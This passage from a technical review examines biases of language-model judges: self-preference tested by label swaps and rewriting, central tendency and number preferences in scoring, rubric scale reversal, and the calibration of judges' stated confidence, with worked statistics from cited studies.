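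The study's abstract and introduction describe its best-known figure, 89.6%, differently. The abstract can be read as saying that the findings that survive the control cover 89.6% of all self-preference. The introduction says that the judges' uncertainty explains an average of 89.6% of it. The tables support the introduction. When the excess replaces the undeserved votes, measured self-preference falls by an average of 89.6% across 50 of the 54 combinations. The other four concern news summaries, and including them raises the average reduction to 93.5%.

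The average across those 50 combinations falls from about 39 percentage points to about 5, so the judges would have given most of their undeserved votes to another model's losing answer too. But this average covers very different judges, and it includes falls of more than 100% where the judge favored the substitute over its own answer. Llama 3.3 70B kept over a third of its original figure on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Some self-preference remained after the control, with a statistically significant excess in 28 of the 54 combinations.

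Asking judges to reason step by step before voting had no consistent effect. Qwen2.5-7B's excess rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points on a mathematics test but fell from 10.3 to −4.8 on MMLU.

The control is imperfect because two answers can lose to the same rival without being equally bad. GPT-4 voted for its own losing news summaries about 20 percentage points less often than for the substitutes. It may have been biased against its own summaries, but the substitutes came from newer models and may have been better.

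A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it still rates its conclusion as correct, a reason that doesn't apply to a different wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, an excess of 8 to 13 points remained for three of the 11 judges, all large: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The other eight had an average below zero. This is the best evidence in the study that some judges favor their own writing and not just their own conclusions, although those three may have written more persuasive explanations.

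All of this requires oracle labels, because the tester has to know which answers lost, but the labels don't have to come from people. Answer keys and code tests supplied them for some datasets, GPT-5 labeled the news summaries, and a panel of three models labeled the other open-ended tasks. Where models supplied the labels, their mistakes carry over into the control.

### Changing only the stated author

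One part of self-preference can be measured with no labels at all. The tester shows a judge the same text twice, once described as its own work and once as another model's. If the text has quality Q, and the two descriptions add L₁ and L₂ to its score, the difference is

(Q + L₁) − (Q + L₂) = L₁ − L₂

Quality cancels whatever its value, so this is an invariance test like the order swap.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on material with no writing style to recognize. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as a character or an event described in one sentence, from a fixed list of 200. Each model repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

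Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's selections scored overall, and left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18, so the result depends partly on leaving them out.

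Next, the researchers told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Scores averaged 0.43 points higher when the selection was described as the judge's own. All ten judges showed this effect, and it made almost no difference whether the description was true. Compared with their scores without any description, six judges gave higher scores to selections described as their own and lower scores to those described as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for selections described as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised theirs for selections described as their own.

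The descriptions named no models because a model's reputation can be a legitimate reason to change a score. If an author is usually reliable, that is some reason to score an uncertain answer higher, so a changed score wouldn't prove bias. Describing the author as "another language model" gives much less reason to lower a score.

Labeling a text as the judge's own can also lower some scores. In a second experiment, the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

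This test measures the effect of a label, not of a style that the judge recognizes or finds familiar. That matters because most judges aren't told who wrote an answer. In the medical experiment, the judges also ranked the answers to 200 of the questions with every author named, and the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Nearly all of that bias was therefore present without labels, and a label swap would have missed it. The story experiment found a clear effect of labels and almost no self-preference without them. The tasks and models differed, but together the results show that measuring one effect can't replace measuring the other. A label swap is most useful for systems that tell a model it is reviewing its own work, such as those in which a model revises its own drafts.

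### Rewriting an answer to hide its author

A tester could check for recognition of style without labels by disguising the judge's own answer and seeing whether the judge changes its verdict. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. On questions where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Kimi-K2's judging accuracy rose from 28.8% to 32.2%, and Mistral-Small-24B's rose from 26.8% to 33.5%.

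They were more careful than most in checking whether the change was harmless. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the replacement and showed no detectable preference. A second check, which needs no answer key, found that the same edits moved a judge's votes much more when the judge had written the edited answer than when it was comparing two other models' answers. Any loss of quality should affect both kinds of comparison about equally, so the extra movement points to an effect specific to the judge having written the answer.

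A judge may favor its own answers because it recognizes them or because the text is familiar. Replacing words makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so a judge that merely favored familiar text would react to the change in the same way as one that recognized its own writing. Replacing two words with synonyms also barely affected recognition. When asked which answer it had written, Kimi-K2 was right 67.0% of the time before the change and 65.9% after it.

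A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges became better at identifying their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, with the difference in style gone, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. Rewriting can't remove that cue without changing the answer's meaning.

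Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same new style. The bias of Llama-3.1-8B, measured against the panel, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But rewriting can bring the two answers closer in quality, which alone would lower this measure. For example, a judge that tosses a coin scores 42 points if the panel gives it 8% of the wins, but 20 points if the panel gives it 30%.

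Rewriting therefore covers only part of what label swaps miss. Comparing how a judge reacts to edits of its own answers and to edits of other models' answers can show, without labels, that it responds to surface features of its own text. The comparison can't measure the whole bias, because some cues survive the edits, and it can't show whether the lost votes were undeserved. When Mahbub and Feng also included the questions that the judge had answered correctly, synonym replacement raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 points, and they needed the answer key to measure these changes.

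## Central tendency and other scoring habits

A pointwise judge gives each answer a number, and it can use the scale badly whatever the answer's length or author. Central tendency is a rater's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, so that poor answers score too high and excellent ones too low. Leniency is scoring everything too high, and severity is scoring everything too low. A number preference is a habit of giving one score more often than the answers warrant. The table shows how four judges might score five answers that deserve scores of 1 to 5.

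| Judge | Deserves 1 | Deserves 2 | Deserves 3 | Deserves 4 | Deserves 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lenient | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Central tendency | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Prefers the number 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Subtracting one point corrects all but one of the lenient judge's scores, but it doesn't help the judge with central tendency. A judge's scores can be compressed even when their average looks right. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. All of them gave too few high and low scores, including Kimi-K2.6, whose average was only 0.01 below the human average. The other models' averages ranged from 0.49 below to 0.28 above.

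Favoring a particular score can even raise a judge's measured accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three language-model judges on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings. The judges exactly matched between 39% and 55% of the ratings, while a rule that gave a constant score matched 60%.

### Comparing leniency between judges

Differences in leniency can be measured without human labels. If two judges score the same essays, a gap between their average scores must come from the judges, not the essays.

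Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a spread of 219 points. All 12 judges' correlations with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal this difference. When Sunkavalli measured each judge against the average of the judges instead of the human scores, the order and the spread stayed the same.

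The same method can detect a change in one judge over time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rescoring 20 essays would usually be enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied. But the comparison applies only to a particular prompt. Rewording the rubric barely changed the order of the judges on the Portuguese essays but changed it considerably on a set of English ones.

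Human scores are still necessary to establish whether the judges as a group are too lenient. A standard model from educational testing shows why. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

Here θᵢ is the quality of summary i, ρᵣ is the severity of rater r, δ_d is the difficulty of scoring well on criterion d, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving from score c to the next one up. Adding the same number to every θ and every ρ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The model therefore fits the ratings equally well whether the whole panel is fair and the summaries are mediocre, or the whole panel is severe and the summaries are good.

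Model judges could realistically share a tendency to score harshly. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language-model judges with human raters on seven sets of material scored on ordered scales. On six of the sets, all three judges scored lower on average than the human raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written rubric, in which case the judges may have applied the rubric correctly.

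### Why a histogram cannot establish central tendency

The obvious way to look for central tendency is to plot how often a judge gives each score. A tall peak in the middle looks suspicious, but the answers themselves may be mostly average. Suppose that, ignoring random noise,

score = a + b × quality

A value of b below 1 means that the judge compresses differences in quality. The variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, is b² times the variance of quality. If the scores have a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5, both of these explanations fit:

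| Explanation | a | b | Mean quality | Variance of quality | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge, similar answers | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1² × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Compressing judge, varied answers | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 |

Knowing which answer received which score doesn't help identify b. If the judge is accurate, an answer that scored 4 has a quality of 4, and one that scored 2 has a quality of 2. If the judge compresses its scores, those answers have qualities of 5 and 1. Both explanations predict the same score for every answer, so collecting more scores wouldn't identify b either.

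Random noise can also hide compression. A judge that halves every difference in quality and then adds large random errors may produce scores as widely spread as an accurate judge's.

Comparing the histogram with human scores for the same items gives better evidence of central tendency. In Rangel and Davalos's study, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The standard deviation of the typical model's scores was 0.62 times that of the human scores. The models therefore use less of the scale than people do, and the material can't explain the difference because it was the same for both. However, some of the spread in the human scores is rater error that a good judge shouldn't reproduce.

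A judge may cluster its scores near the middle of the scale on one task but not on another. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) examined Jev, a commercial model that returns scores and probabilities but no text. When Jev rated humor, 59% of its scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 20% of the average human ratings. When it rated relevance, its scores were more spread out than the human ones.

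### The clock-drawing study

The Clock Drawing Test asks a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Raters score the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and a low score may be a sign of cognitive impairment. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested models on 597 drawings that people had already scored. They chose 100 drawings at each score, except for 0, where only 97 were available. Because the sample is balanced, if a model gives few extreme scores, the reason can't be a lack of very good or very bad drawings.

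GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four language models. Its scores differed from human scores by 0.67 points on average and were within one point on 92% of drawings. A smaller vision model, trained on scored drawings from the same source, had an average error of 0.52 points and was within one point on 91%. GPT-5's errors were concentrated at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, it gave 57 a score of 1, and of the 100 that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the language models they tested have a pronounced central tendency.

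Errors at the ends of a bounded scale are weak evidence of central tendency, because they can only point inward. Suppose a judge adds −1, 0 or +1 to the correct score at random, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 5 to 5. Drawings that deserve a 0 will average 0.33, and those that deserve a 5 will average 4.67. A line fitted to the judge's average scores will have a slope of 0.90 instead of 1, even though the judge has no preference for the middle.

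Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with the vision model. GPT-5 made errors toward the center on 34.0% of drawings and the vision model on 25.6%, a statistically significant difference. But GPT-5 also made more errors overall. The published figures imply that it scored about 57% of drawings wrong, and the vision model about 42%. Errors toward the center therefore made up about 59% of GPT-5's errors and 61% of the vision model's, so by this measure GPT-5 had no stronger tendency toward the center than the vision model. The difference between their slopes was also small, at 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096).

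A better test compares errors in both directions between neighboring scores. If errors were random, about as many drawings should move from 1 to 0 as from 0 to 1. GPT-5 moved 57 drawings from 0 to 1 and only 2 from 1 to 0, which random error can't explain. It could partly distinguish the two groups, giving a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to 2% of those that deserved a 1. But it gave 0s too rarely, either because it avoids the end of the scale or because it interprets "not recognizable as a clock" more literally than the human raters did.

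At the top of the scale, by contrast, GPT-5 seems hardly able to distinguish a 5 from a 4. It gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4, and the rates are similar. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that GPT-5 can give a 5 but holds back, but a judge that was only holding back would still give more of its 5s to the best drawings. A judge that is unsure whether a drawing deserves a 3, 4 or 5 can sensibly choose 4, because it will be off by at most one point.

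When Zhang and colleagues gave 30 scored examples to GPT-5, five for each score, its accuracy on drawings that people had given the top score rose from 22% to 52%. Its accuracy on drawings with the bottom score rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language from the prompt lowered accuracy at the top score to 5%. Because neither change removed central tendency, the researchers conclude that it is intrinsic to these models. But the large gain at the top score suggests that GPT-5's problem was partly a lack of information about where people drew the line between 4 and 5.

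### Errors and differences in the human scores

Human scores contain errors, so grouping answers by those scores can make a judge's scores look compressed. Some of the essays with the highest human scores were scored too generously, so even a perfect judge would give that group lower scores on average than the raters did. It would likewise give the lowest-scored group higher scores. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found that the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth, but warned that this effect inflates both figures.

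Sunkavalli therefore repeated the analysis on four sets of English essays, each scored by two human raters, grouping the essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. The second rater's errors don't affect the grouping, so they shouldn't create false compression. Compression was clear in two sets, absent in the third and reversed in the fourth.

A judge's scores can also look compressed because it weights qualities differently from human raters. In Rangel and Davalos's study, essay length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human scores but only 0.42 with the typical model's. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points above the human scores and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them. If human raters reward length and a judge gives it little weight, the judge's scores will look compressed next to theirs even if it uses the full range for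 other qualities. The human scores don't show whether the judge or the raters weighted length correctly.

### Asking the judge for random numbers

Some probes look for number preferences without any reference scores. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, ask a judge to pick a random integer on the scoring scale. An unbiased generator would give every number the same probability, so they treat any departure from this as a number preference and try to correct for it:

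1. Write 100 versions of the request for a random number and keep the 10 that the model finds most predictable.
2. Average the probabilities that the model gives each number y across those requests. Call the result P_random(y).
3. Calculate a correction B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y), where U(y) is the equal probability that every number should have.
4. When the model judges an answer, add λB(y) to its logit (the raw value it computes before converting to probabilities) for each score y. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction.

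For example, each number on a scale of 0 to 5 should come up one time in six. If the model gives 5 a probability of one third, B(5) is log(1/2), or about −0.69. With λ = 1, the correction halves the weight on 5 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With λ = 0.1, it reduces the weight by about 7%.

Asato and colleagues tested five small open models. Llama and Prometheus favored the highest numbers, Gemma favored both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral often favored 1. None favored the middle, so the probe measures something other than central tendency. The preferences also changed with the range of the scale, and changed considerably when the researchers put the judging instructions before the request. The table shows the average rank correlation between the five judges' scores and human scores.

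| Task | No correction | Correction from plain requests | Correction from requests with task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 |

The averages improved on all four tasks, but the largest gain came mostly from one model. On sentence similarity, Llama's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47 with the task instructions. The other four models' average rose from about 0.75 to 0.78. An older method, which measures a model's preferences by giving it an empty input such as "N/A", did better on average on helpfulness and relatedness.

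The probe's main weakness is that the numbers a model picks most often at random aren't necessarily the ones it overuses when judging. For helpfulness, four of the five judges gave most answers a 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, while the most common human score was 4. But the models rarely chose 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made that score even more likely.

An uneven distribution of random numbers also doesn't prove a judging error, since a model could be bad at choosing random numbers and good at scoring essays. The correction also needs human labels. Asato and colleagues chose λ for each task using 208 to 1,500 human-scored items, and the best value on those items didn't always work well on others. When they raised the upper limit on λ from 1 to 10, the task-specific correction's average correlation on summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314.

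### Reversing the scale

A judge's verdict shouldn't depend on whether "excellent" is called 5 or 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, test this by reversing the numbers in the rubric and keeping the descriptions. They convert each reversed score sʳ back to the normal scale with

s̃ = (lowest score + highest score) − sʳ

On a scale of 1 to 5, this is 6 − sʳ, so a reversed score of 1 becomes a 5. They then compare two rates of exact agreement. A_flip is the share of items on which the normal score matches the converted one, and A_floor is the share on which two runs with the normal rubric match. The difference is the repeat-adjusted deficit:

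Δ = A_floor − A_flip

The table shows six of their seven judges on SummEval.

| Judge | Agreement between normal runs | Agreement after reversal | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

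Reversal affects Gemma-4-31B about four times as much as GPT-5.4, even though the two models show similar agreement after reversal. Gemma almost always repeats its own scores when nothing changes, so more of its disagreement after reversal is due to the reversal itself.

Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the deficit exceeded 0.02 in 30 of 35 cases, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero. Kim and colleagues describe 0.02 as a practical reference point, not a statistical test. The choice of baseline slightly affects the size of the deficit. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, the judge agreed with itself less often across repeated runs with the reversed rubric than with the normal one, and averaging the two baselines lowered its deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points.

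These results show that the judges' scores depend on the numerals as well as the descriptions, but they don't show why. A judge may be biased toward high numbers, or it may sometimes score as if the scale were not reversed and give an excellent answer a 5. It would help to report the direction and size of the changes as well as the rate of exact agreement.

The direction is informative because reversal can separate a preference for high numbers from leniency, much as swapping two answers isolates position bias. Suppose an answer deserves q, the judge is lenient by l, and it adds h because it prefers high numbers. Ignoring the limits of the scale, its two scores are

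normal score = q + l + h

converted score = q + l − h

Half the difference between the two scores is the number preference, h, regardless of the answer's quality, q. Their average is q + l, so averaging removes the number preference but leaves the leniency, l. This assumes that h is the same in both directions, an assumption Kim and colleagues deliberately avoid.

In their experiments, averaging a normal run with a reversed run raised agreement with human scores or correct answers in most cases, compared with a single run. But averaging any two runs can reduce noise, and none of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark showed a clear advantage for mixing directions over both averaging two normal runs and averaging two reversed runs. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, a benchmark of helpfulness and safety, mixing directions was 2.8 points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.2 points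 more accurate than two reversed runs, so most of the gain probably came from the reversed rubric working better.

Scale reversal can't detect central tendency. A judge that gives every answer a 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 has a converted score of 6 − 3 = 3, so its agreement is perfect and its deficit is 0. On a scale of 1 to 10, a judge that always gives a 5 would fail, because its converted score is 6. But a judge that consistently rates excellent answers as good and poor ones as average will pass on either scale, because it chooses the same wrong description before and after the reversal and gives the number that matches it.

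### Reordering the rubric and renaming the scores

Changing the rubric in other ways can reveal similar habits. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows how often two judges changed their scores on BiGGen Bench, which has a separate rubric for each task.

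| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Letter grades | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |

The researchers did not measure how often scores change on an identical rerun, so some of these changes may be random. On the same benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that such a rerun changed 3% of Gemma-4-31B's scores and 19% of GPT-5-mini's.

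A high rate of change also doesn't mean the new rubric is worse. When the descriptions ran from 5 to 1, Qwen3-8B changed nearly half its scores, but its rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522. GPT-4o's rose from 0.567 to 0.584. Without human scores, a tester would know that the order mattered but not which order to use.

Li, Dou and colleagues also added a reference answer with a score of 5 to the prompt, and GPT-4o changed 45.5% of its scores. A good reference answer gives the judge new information, so this isn't an invariance test. Adding one generally made the judges more accurate.

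Judges can also be sensitive to the range of the scale. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) addresses this problem. To test for it, a tester could renumber a scale of 1 to 5 as 3 to 7 and subtract 2 from each new score. A judge that always gives a 3 would fail, because its converted score would be 1. But a judge that always chooses the middle description would pass, because it would give a 3 on the old scale and a 5 on the new one, which converts back to 3. Renumbering can therefore reveal a bias toward a particular number, but detecting a bias toward the middle requires answers whose correct scores are known, such as answers written to deserve the lowest or highest score.

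## Calibration

Many judges give a confidence level with each verdict. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. Developers rely on calibration when they accept confident verdicts automatically and send the rest to a person.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

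ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the accuracy in the bin and conf_b is its average confidence. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115. This judge is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals the difference between its average confidence (83.5%) and its overall accuracy (72%).

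Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the tester draws the bins, and a low value doesn't mean the confidence is useful. If a judge got 72 of 100 verdicts right and stated 72% confidence every time, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence wouldn't help find the 28 errors. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

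### Why outputs alone cannot establish calibration

Suppose a judge states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 verdicts. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 if 900 of them are right and 0.30 if 600 are. The judge's outputs are the same in both cases, so ECE can't be calculated from them alone.

Labels from one task don't guarantee calibration on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with two hypothetical tasks that look identical without labels. The answers are right 25% of the time on one task and 75% on the other. A method with no labels from either task must report the same probability for both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points on at least one of them.

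### Two bounds that need no labels

A judge's outputs can still prove that it is miscalibrated. ECE is at least as large as the gap between the average stated probability and the actual frequency, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in an average but not in ECE. The two derivations below use this bound and assume that every pair has a true winner, that the judge must pick a winner, and that it sees each pair in both orders.

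The slot bound uses the probability p that the judge gives to the first answer being better. Over both orders, the better answer comes first exactly half the time. If p̄ is the average of p, then

calibration error of p ≥ |p̄ − 0.5|

The earlier judge, which flipped on 20 of 100 pairs and always toward the first slot, picked the first slot in 120 of its 200 verdicts. If it was 90% confident each time, p was 0.9 in those 120 verdicts and 0.1 in the other 80. That makes p̄ 0.58, which is 0.08 above 0.5, so the calibration error is at least 0.08.

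This bound can reveal a fault that ordinary ECE misses. If the judge is right on all 80 steady pairs, then 180 of its 200 verdicts (90%) are right, which matches its stated confidence and gives an ECE of 0. But that confidence is too high for the 120 verdicts that favor the first slot, of which only 100 (83%) are right, and too low for the 80 that favor the second, which are all right.

The flip bound uses the judge's confidence in whichever answer it picked. As shown earlier, a flip rate of f means that at least f/2 of the verdicts are wrong, so accuracy is at most 1 − f/2. If c̄ is the average confidence over both orders, then

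overconfidence ≥ c̄ − (1 − f/2)

If a judge's flip rate is 0.3, its accuracy can't exceed 0.85, so a judge with an average confidence of 0.95 is overconfident by at least 0.10. A tester can repeat the calculation on only the pairs where the judge was highly confident in both orders, since choosing them requires no labels. This may reveal overconfidence that the overall average hides.

True ties weaken the flip bound, as they weaken the bound on error. If two-thirds of the flips in this example were on tied pairs, the cap on accuracy would rise from 0.85 to 0.95, and an average confidence of 0.95 would no longer prove overconfidence. The flip bound also can't show that a judge is underconfident, because no flip rate proves an accuracy above 50%, and a judge choosing between two answers has little reason to state a confidence below 50%.

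Passing both tests is not evidence of calibration, because a developer can guarantee a pass. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the probability a judge assigns to an answer over both orders and uses the average as the judge's confidence. The averaged judge never flips, and its mean probability for the first slot is exactly 0.5, so both bounds fall to zero. But the ECE of these averages, measured against human preferences for four judges on three benchmarks, ranged from 0.062 to 0.174.

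### Three kinds of confidence

A judge's "confidence" can mean three different quantities:

- Stated confidence is a number that the judge writes when the prompt asks for one.
- Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the word or letter of its verdict, such as "A", just before producing it. Many commercial models don't reveal it.
- Agreement across samples is the share of repeated runs that return the most common verdict.

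By the agreement measure, a judge that makes the same mistake in ten runs out of ten is 100% confident in it.

Token probabilities tend to be extreme. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares them with the judge's stated probabilities on 490 pairs. The average gap per bin between predicted probability and actual win rate was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. Most token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. When the token probability that answer A would win was about 3%, A won 31% of the time. The stated probabilities also had large errors. When the judge gave A about a 69% chance, A won 46% of the time.

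Stated confidence can have a low ECE and still be useless for finding errors. In Badshah and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-14B had an ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.140 for its token probability, but its AUROC was only 0.502, compared with 0.739 for token probability. Across all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.450 and 0.502, so these judges were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. A developer who chose between the two measures by ECE alone would often have chosen stated confidence.

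### Overconfidence on JudgeBench

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) made the broadest labeled comparison of the three measures in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They tested 14 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. To measure agreement, they ran each judge ten times at temperature 0.7. The table shows six of the models, with accuracy taken from the runs in which they asked the judge to state its confidence.

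| Judge | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of agreement | ECE of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.12 | 0.13 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.35 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

No measure was best for every judge. Agreement among repeated verdicts worked well for DeepSeek-R1 but nearly doubled the error for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1's figures imply that about 98% of its repeated verdicts agreed, but only 63% of its final verdicts were right.

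The accuracies in the table look too low for a choice between two answers, probably because of the benchmark's scoring rule. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as a failure. Random guessing therefore scores 25% rather than 50%, which would explain how Mistral-Nemo scored 20%.

If Tian and colleagues used the same rule, their figures overstate overconfidence. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, flips on 30 and is wrong in both orders on 10. It is right in 150 of 200 verdicts, or 75%, so a stated confidence of 75% would be perfectly calibrated. Under the strict rule, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, its accuracy is 60% and its ECE is 0.15, an inflation equal to half the flip rate.

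For the best judges, this could account for most of the apparent overconfidence. A judge with strict accuracy *a* can be right in at most (1 + *a*)/2 of its single verdicts, and it reaches that ceiling only if every failed pair is a flip. For Qwen3-235B the ceiling is 88.7%, and its average stated confidence was at most about 89.2%. For GPT-4o the ceiling is 74.9%. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every level, as its large ECE suggests, its average confidence was about 89%, so it was overconfident by at least 14 points whichever rule applied. Weaker judges are therefore still badly overconfident, but the evidence about the strongest ones is less clear.

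Newer models are not all overconfident, at least when they answer questions rather than judge answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without inside knowledge. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and Claude was underconfident on all four types of question. Five models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was among the newest. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

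### Reading confidence from a judge's activations

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried to estimate a judge's confidence from its activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. They recorded the activations at the last token of each judgment and trained a linear model to predict from them whether the verdict was right. They trained it on verdicts with known labels from PPE, a collection of about 23,000 pairs, then applied it to two benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the ECE for Llama 70B.

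| Test items | Stated confidence | Agreement over 10 runs | Read from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, pairs with a correct answer | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The method did best on pairs like those it was trained on, and it still beat the alternatives on JudgeBench. It did worse on RewardBench, where the pairs are easier. Radharapu and colleagues explain that their method gives cautious estimates, while a judge that always states high confidence looks well calibrated when most of its verdicts are right. For example, the stated confidence of a Llama 8B model trained for judging had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench, so a published calibration figure describes a judge only on the items tested.

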